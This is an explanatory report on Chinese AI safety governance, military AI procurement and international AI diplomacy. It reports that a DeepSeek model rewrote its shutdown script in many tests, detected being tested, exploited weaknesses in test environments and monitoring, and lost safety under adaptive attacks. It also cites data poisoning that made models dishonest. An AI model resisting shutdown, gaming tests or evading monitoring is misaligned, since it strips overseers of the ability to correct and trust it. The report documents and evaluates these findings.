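DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models, and the results came out on 26 November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto them.

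These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a result, but an assessor still has an interest in being hired again, by DeepSeek or by a competitor that saw how the first job went. Concordia AI also used the model through an API, as an ordinary customer would, so it judged the model only by its answers, without examining its inner workings or training.

The testers compared DeepSeek's model with its predecessor from April, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 from China, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested it with and without guardrails, the extra filters that a company runs on its own servers. People who download an open-weight model do not get these filters with it.

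| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory problems or DNA sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to catch than its predecessor; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less than other models |
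| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; sometimes rewrites the script meant to shut it down |

DeepSeek's model was less capable than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas, but its behaviour was more worrying. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. When attackers adapted their prompts to get round its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI concluded that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily safer to deploy.

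The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to how often the model would resist shutdown in real use. The testers often saw signs that the model had detected it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the test as fiction and act out the role of a rebellious machine. The testers also saw it looking up answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, though it rarely found an exact shortcut.

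A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar findings from a Chinese AI safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

American comparisons have been less favorable. In June 2026, CNAS cited a finding that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That ratio doesn't show how often either failed, since 60 percent against 5 percent gives the same ratio as 6 percent against 0.5 percent. DeepSeek later released the version that Concordia AI found substantially safer than its predecessor.

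### Company promises and who checks them

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no inspector can penalise a company for breaking them.

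*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes what leading developers put in their safety frameworks. The developers plan to test the full extent of a model's abilities, usually during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards are not good enough. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year.

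China's domestic pledge of December 2024 had broader support from Chinese companies. Besides DeepSeek and Alibaba, its 17 signatories included Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, the security company Qihoo 360 and a ByteDance subsidiary. According to the China Media Project, the pledge proposed a system for testing models during development. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on agents, in an initiative led by an industry alliance. An industry group can shame a member that ignores its promises, but it may be reluctant to do so because it needs its members' goodwill.

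Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more exact about what should trigger action. In 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI that covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each danger, a "yellow line" marks an early warning and a "red line" marks an intolerable level of risk. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, they should add safeguards and restrict its use, and if it crosses the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

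The laboratory tested recent frontier models against these lines in 2025 and found some in the yellow zone but none in the red. In later tests, mixing as little as 1 to 5 percent bad data into a model's training could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. But the laboratory helped draw the lines it tested against, and it has no power to make a company stop. TC260 gave the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, a route to wider influence in March 2026 by making him chair of its new working group on AI safety standards.

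DeepSeek published a policy that borrows from this work on 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia AI's assessment. It refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers for each danger.

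| Tier | The model's dangerous abilities | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, a possible phased release and approval by an ethics committee |
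| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Proof of a safe margin below the red line, and committee approval |

Because the tiers are relative, a model can move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a rival publishes a stronger one. This is partly reasonable, since releasing a model adds little danger when anyone can already download a more dangerous one. But if every company used the same rule, each could cite the last release to justify its own. The red-line analysis could prevent this, but DeepSeek requires it only from L2 upwards.

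V4 Pro 0813 would probably be rated L1 for every danger, because Concordia AI found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models. It would therefore not receive extra scrutiny under the tiers, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in many tests. DeepSeek recognises that ability is only part of the risk. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so. It tests every model it plans to publish without guardrails, so its standard assessments could still catch bad behaviour.

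DeepSeek will mostly check its own safety work. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety, law and product, and invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. Staff who test models must be independent of those who release them. DeepSeek will state in each new model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has followed its own rules.

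DeepSeek says it will hold back a release if the risk is unacceptable. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The two leading American companies have already accepted delays at the training stage, before release. Liu reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

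Chinese regulators do little to check these promises. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who helped persuade the CAC to soften its 2023 rules, has said that China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She says frontier regulation mainly depends on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time (quoted in Ding 2026, *ChinAI #351*).

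### CnAISDA and CAICT

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 at an event beside the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English name. "Network" is also more accurate than "Association", since its members are existing institutions.

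Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Its listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Canada, France and India have also built their AI safety institutes from existing organisations, so CnAISDA's similar structure does not by itself suggest a lack of seriousness.

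One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little connection to AI safety. It belongs to MIIT and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at WAIC in 2025, CnAISDA held the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Several of CnAISDA's members also test models. Singer and colleagues say the tests look for outputs ranging from answers that might damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

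CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, is the member with the most regular testing programme. In *ChinAI #315*, Jeffrey Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still active and judged CAICT's to be clearly the most regularly updated. He first thought it had narrowed to testing for little more than false answers, but later corrected this because he had missed its tests of coding models.

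Those July 2025 tests covered 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its safest class. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, which makes them less useful to customers choosing between models and puts less pressure on companies with bad scores. Anonymity may also be necessary to get companies to take part.

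Some of CAICT's other work shows how closely Chinese testers connect safety with censorship. CAICT tested DeepSeek-R1 with the Ant Group and found sensitive content in 6 percent of the model's written reasoning, which it called a new kind of content security risk. It also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200 percent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new topics. In the first results, agents that run on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

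Companies chose whether to register for CAICT's tests in June and July 2026. CAICT would then publish the results and issue certificates. The certificates give careful companies a reason to enter, but companies that expect to do badly can stay away. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities were also building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

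### What scientists and the public think

Several prominent Chinese scientists have warned about catastrophic risks, and some signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of AI helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium". He also expected truly autonomous AGI to take another 15 to 20 years. These statements show that concern is respectable among senior scientists, but those who sign warnings or lecture publicly on risk are not representative of researchers in general.

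Opinion polls mostly cover everyday AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The question did not mention extinction or loss of control, so a person could agree and still fear both. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and well-off than the population as a whole.

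Polling on severe risks is also harder in China than in most democracies. Foreign organisations must use licensed survey agencies, and their social surveys need official approval. Respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the Party promotes, which would make support for it look stronger than it is. They might also overstate their concern about loss of control, since Xi has now endorsed that concern himself.

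## What can open sources show about Chinese military AI?

Open sources show fairly well what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants from AI and who its suppliers are. They show much less about which systems its units use or how well those systems work. Researchers rely mainly on military writings about future war and on the PLA's procurement notices. Some of these notices name models that DeepSeek and Alibaba also offer to the public.

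### "Intelligentized" warfare

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) summarises the three stages of military modernisation that Chinese leaders describe. Mechanisation brings in advanced machinery, and informatisation adds networks and data. Intelligentisation (智能化, *zhinenghua*) uses AI and other new technologies to analyse the data, so that commanders decide faster and strike more precisely. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) describes the expected result as a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. The PLA is still working on both the second and third stages.

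Elsa Kania first wrote about the term "intelligentized warfare" in early 2017. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), published that November, used open Chinese-language documents to set out what military thinkers hoped AI would do. CNAS noted that some of them expected a "singularity" in combat, when decisions would come too fast for people to keep up. The idea then reached official texts. In its 2019 defence white paper, quoted by Kania (2020), the government said that such warfare "is on the horizon". It also worried about "technology surprise" and a growing "generation gap", which suggests that it thought China was behind. Xi Jinping called for faster progress on military AI in his reports to the last two Party congresses.

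An officer's essay may express only the author's view, unlike a white paper, which states the government's position. NIDS (2022), from a Japanese defence research institute, attributes the white papers to the State Council's information office and a 2018 essay in the military newspaper PLA Daily to its three named authors. Kania gives particular weight to writers from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Even so, Kania found that PLA authors use "intelligentisation" somewhat inconsistently. Writing about the "battlefield singularity" is therefore better evidence of what some officers imagine than of what the PLA plans.

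PLA writers also disagree about how far to rely on machines. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), Wang Ronghui, a scholar once associated with a PLA engineering academy, argues that AI makes fighting more efficient but that winning takes human initiative and creativity. PLA Daily has long taken a similar position, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that it will hold. A position that the military's own newspaper has repeated for years carries more weight than one scholar's essay, but it does not limit what engineers may build.

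### How researchers count military purchases

Purchasing notices are more concrete than essays because units publish them to get products. CSET built an early dataset from 343 notices of AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. Its 2021 report on the data, *Harnessed Lightning*, found a focus on undersea vehicles and on jamming American sensors and networks.

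In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) assembled a much larger set of contract awards covering 2023 and 2024. They searched notices for Chinese keywords, then checked the titles against a second list. Separately, they used an OpenAI model to classify each notice as AI-related or not under their definition, and a person decided when the two methods disagreed. This left 2,857 awards, won by 1,560 organisations.

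The definition is broad, so some of the contracts may have little to do with AI. It covers anything that "may involve" AI systems, as well as suitable hardware and data collection, and the second keyword list includes words as general as "data" and "server".

McFaul and colleagues then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. The first two figures below for state-owned companies are calculated from the study's other totals.

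| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Companies in the last group won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Some also have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as non-state because it does not report a state owner, but a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it and two regional governments made large investments in it.

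Civilian universities sell to the PLA too. Tsinghua University, a centre of Chinese work on AI safety, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

The PLA published 1,249 AI-related awards between May and December 2024, up 20 percent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, although the study reports a 16 percent rise. Comparing either count with the 343 notices from 2020 would be misleading because the later researchers searched differently.

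### What the PLA asks for

Award notices identify suppliers, but requests for proposals say more about what a unit wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large share of them by hand. They did not count requests by purpose, since many were vague or covered several purposes at once. Their examples include:

- software that predicts unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data
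- a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away
- sonar analysis to identify submarines, and programs that combine satellite, radar and video data to track ships
- a library of faked video and audio, built from material in at least ten languages
- tools that search phones for deleted data and signs of gambling, possibly to monitor the PLA's own personnel

Most of the projects had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying many ideas cheaply and probably expects a good number to fail.

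More recent requests name particular language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a unit that wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware but could not tell how much the PLA uses. They argue for tighter chip controls, so they have a reason to emphasise these cases.

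DeepSeek was the most popular choice in 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek models and only one mentioning Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. It found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the Reuters story.

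By November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives had reported that the PLA had also explored using Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees cite a training system for cyberattacks with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. McFaul and Bresnick had quoted the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice in Anhui province, so both reports probably describe the same purchase.

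Contractors can adapt DeepSeek's open-weight models without asking the company, so a tender that names DeepSeek does not show that it works with the PLA. The House committees have different evidence about Zhipu, reporting that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees do not know what was discussed.

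Research papers can also show which methods Chinese laboratories have tried, though the armed forces may never have adopted the results. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had distilled OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese defence systems.

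### Secret and vanished notices

All these studies leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems. In McFaul and colleagues' data, the contracts with a published value totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military.

The omissions probably also make private companies look more important than they are. The PLA advertises contracts openly partly to find suppliers it does not already know, but it has usually bought major weapons directly from state-owned companies. A new supplier that does well on a public contract can later receive more valuable work that is secret or invitation-only and so does not appear in the data.

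Withdrawn notices also make findings hard to verify. Probasco and colleagues studied requests that are no longer online, and they did not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. Other researchers can contact them but cannot check the originals. McFaul and colleagues also lacked a set of contracts from January to April 2023. If the PLA now publishes less, a future fall in the number of notices could reflect greater secrecy rather than less buying.

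### What Chinese officials told Gregory Allen

Tenders don't show motives, so interviews remain useful. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) found that Chinese officials feared an AI arms race but thought military use of AI was inevitable. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, and his report for CNAS draws on meetings with foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank experts and company executives.

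The two beliefs are compatible, because a government that expects its rivals to build AI weapons whatever it does can dislike the race and still join it. However, officials who meet an American visitor at a conference have reason to stress their fears and present their own programme as a response to another country's.

Later evidence supports the second belief more clearly than the first. The purchasing records show the PLA seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including space and cyberspace, and awarding more contracts in 2024 than in 2023. Some concern has persisted. The security minister included AI's effect on warfare among his six risks in 2026, and China has agreed with the United States that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither fact shows that fear of an arms race has made the PLA buy less AI.

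### Claims of superiority and signs of weakness

Claims that China leads in military AI often rely on its civilian technology or on what its strategists hope to achieve. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, quoted by DefenseScoop, said that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but it was describing commercial and academic work. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claim that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, with equal accuracy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek compares with the models an opponent would use now.

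Chinese specialists are often more cautious. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These specialists saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA was still behind in developing and using it. The writers may exaggerate weaknesses to win funding, and most of the articles appeared before ChatGPT.

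The PLA's own requests for decision-support software point to a problem with command. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA wants the software partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. The software could make this problem worse, since an officer with poor judgement may also fail to notice when the software is wrong.

Data is another difficulty. Many of the maritime requests were for basic measurements of ocean noise, temperature and salt content, which an AI system needs to detect submarines. The few requests about monitoring objects in space were mostly for collecting data that AI might use later. Other units wanted help moving data between incompatible networks. These requests show that the work is unfinished, but they do not prove that China is behind, because other armed forces have similar problems.

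Chinese tests of DeepSeek have found faults too. According to Jamestown, experts at a PLA artillery and air defence academy judged the R1 model too large for small drones, and the V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress. Some of these tests were too small to be reliable.

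China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has little recent combat data for training or testing AI. It can partly make up for this with simulations, and one company won a $222,111 contract for a virtual drone training system. But a simulation can only include enemy behaviour that its designers thought of. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) assesses the PLA's readiness for battle partly through interviews with military personnel and officials who have encountered it in the field, from countries including the United States, India, Japan and the Philippines. They can describe how Chinese crews behave, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose a manoeuvre.

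### Systems in use

A few reports describe systems in use, not only plans and purchases. The PLA's Rocket Force has flown Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, although the flights do not show how much AI the drone uses. An engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets has said that his team uses DeepSeek in its research. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that PLA units already use a language model launched in 2023 for planning and intelligence analysis. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, more cautiously considers it "very likely" that the PLA has adapted language models for intelligence work, but only "likely" that it has bought generative AI for that purpose.

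None of this evidence shows how often the systems are right, how many units have them or whether they keep working when an enemy jams their communications. It also doesn't show whether an officer has to approve each target that a program suggests, or how long the officer has to decide.

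## What kind of international cooperation on AI does China seek?

China seeks cooperation that spreads AI to developing countries, gives the United Nations the main role and leaves each government free to regulate the technology as it likes. It has put most of its effort into its own initiatives, with partners mainly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. It has agreed on much less with the United States: a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of these agreements is known to limit what developers in either country may build.

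### From an initiative to an action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under its short list of principles, governments should keep AI under human control and test systems according to their risk. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, highlights two other principles: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a public good developed under the UN. Both suit the Chinese government, which resents foreign criticism of its censorship and foreign limits on its access to chips.

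Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, accepted that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. That July the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

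The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was more detailed. China released it at WAIC, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. Concordia AI counted 13 proposals, including several that would help manage severe risks. Under these, countries would share platforms for safety tests and recognise one another's results, exchange information about threats, and make AI systems traceable so that investigators could follow up misuse. They would also write safety guidelines for open-source developers.

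Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect. China issued it in the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and named no ministry to carry it out. More than 30 countries and international organisations attended a ministerial meeting during the same conference. Official summaries of the meeting focused on closing gaps between rich and poor countries and gave less attention to safety.

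Other countries made this shift too. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the summits in Paris and India moved from safety towards development and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. The report treats security as a minimum that countries must protect while they work to make AI affordable. A developing country without a frontier laboratory could reasonably set the same priorities.

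### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed what became WAICO at the 2025 conference. He gave few details, and the choice of Shanghai as its headquarters was only "tentative". On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and is based in Shanghai. At WAIC the next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

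The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries soon joined, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. None of the 37 members belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not members either. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though China accounts for well over a third of that population.

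Joining WAICO seems to oblige a country to do very little about AI, so a government could join without changing its AI laws. Xinhua reports that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, voting and membership, and that membership will not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Neither Xinhua nor SESEC mentions any duty to test models, report accidents or limit computing power.

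Even these light obligations are not yet fully in place. China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement when its legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to begin full operation.

Its first priority is to train people and improve access to AI in developing countries. Its second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to promote AI+ programmes suited to local conditions. Its third is to support the UN's work. Safety appears among the aims of the founding agreement but is not one of the three priorities.

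Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. If all the places went to the other 37 members, each member would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not give a country the means to build its own models.

Matching supply and demand could matter more, because China has a great deal to supply. The Fudan report gives the example of Malaysia, where one company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national platform uses adapted models from Z.ai. The report presents this as a way for Malaysia to keep control of its data. The arrangement also creates customers for Chinese chipmakers. In the newsletter AI Under Heaven, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute calls WAIC a "shopfront" for China's AI products and its ideas on governance.

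Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society describes a competitive and a complementary interpretation of WAICO. In the competitive interpretation, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO's plans for training, data and computing power closely match those of a fund that Guterres has proposed, and WAICO and the fund could work together. Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intent, and the complementary one is right about what WAICO would do.

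China's diplomacy gives the competitive interpretation some support. In 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, rejected duplication in AI governance and said the UN should remain at the centre. China then founded a separate organisation, WAICO. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, had met in Geneva ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Governments at the Dialogue put capacity building first, while most of the non-government groups that sent submissions put safety first. WAICO's priorities therefore match both what many governments say they want and what China wants to sell.

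### Talks with Washington

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they stressed different complaints in their published accounts. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts, which makes it their best-documented agreement on AI. The agreement has no means of verification, and neither country gave up a weapon it was known to be building.

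Xi told Donald Trump in autumn 2025 that China and the United States had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025). The two countries launched a new AI dialogue around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
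| Lima, November 2024 | People must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails" | Xi spoke of a relationship of "strategic stability" |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents; Trump adopts the term "super intelligence" | The foreign ministry "attaches importance" to Trump's new term |

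The evidence for the May 2026 summit is weaker than for Lima. CFR's *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*, a briefing on the visit's second day, noted that both governments published accounts of the first day but that information on the second day came mostly from interviews with American officials. Trump's remark about guardrails also came from an interview. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concluded that AI received only "a light touch". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

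ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". This is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. If America is willing to talk only because it is ahead, they have to expect it to become less willing as Chinese models improve, or to use the talks to stay ahead.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*, report that the two governments promised to hold talks on AI and to set up a way to tell each other about AI incidents. Neither announced looser export controls. Jerdén had expected Xi to seek looser American controls, and concluded that the visit brought progress on cooperation without clearly improving China's access to American technology. The two sides had launched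 a dialogue four months earlier and were still establishing one, which suggests that little had happened in between.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel would work only if companies reported incidents to their own governments and those governments chose to share the information. At WAIC in 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and groups at Oxford and Tsinghua held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI.

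Trump and Xi discussed AI again around their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, and joint guardrails came up once more. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to a limit on training, so the word commits neither government to much. China's reply in September to Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" was also noncommittal. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese ministry "attaches importance" to the term, but the ministry has not said whether it thinks superintelligence is near or dangerous.

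### Chinese replies to calls for a slowdown

China has been less receptive to American developers' proposals to slow down. In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Heads of several companies called for a slowdown in September. China's foreign ministry accused the developers of "fearmongering", and state media accused them of Cold War thinking.

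The charge is in tension with the warnings that Xi and the Party journal Qiushi gave in the same year. Officials can hold both positions if they accept that AI might escape human control but distrust Americans who propose to do something about it. A slowdown that kept both countries' AI at its current level would preserve America's lead. If Washington also kept its export controls, Chinese companies would give up progress while still short of chips.

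Chinese contacts told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They most often asked for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which they described as an easy way to show good faith. Graylin thinks that proposals about losing control of AI are unlikely to win much support from Chinese regulators, and that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons has better prospects.

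Some Chinese experts are more receptive than the foreign ministry. Gao Wen insisted in December that development is paramount, which is close to the official reply, but the legal scholar Zhou Hui wants the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous projects within China. In a May 2026 headline, Concordia AI described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic" about the new dialogue with Washington. An expert could be optimistic about the dialogue and still oppose any limit on Chinese laboratories.

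### What the scientists agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by prominent computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada, began in Britain in October 2023. Each meeting ended with a joint statement:

- Britain, October 2023: governments should require developers to register very capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
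- Beijing, March 2024: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers.
- Venice, September 2024: countries should treat AI safety as a global public good, prepare together for emergencies and pay for research on verification.
- Shanghai, July 2025: developers should prove that their systems are safe, and countries should commit to red lines on behaviour that others can verify.

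The earlier statements mostly described future dangers. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, also signed.

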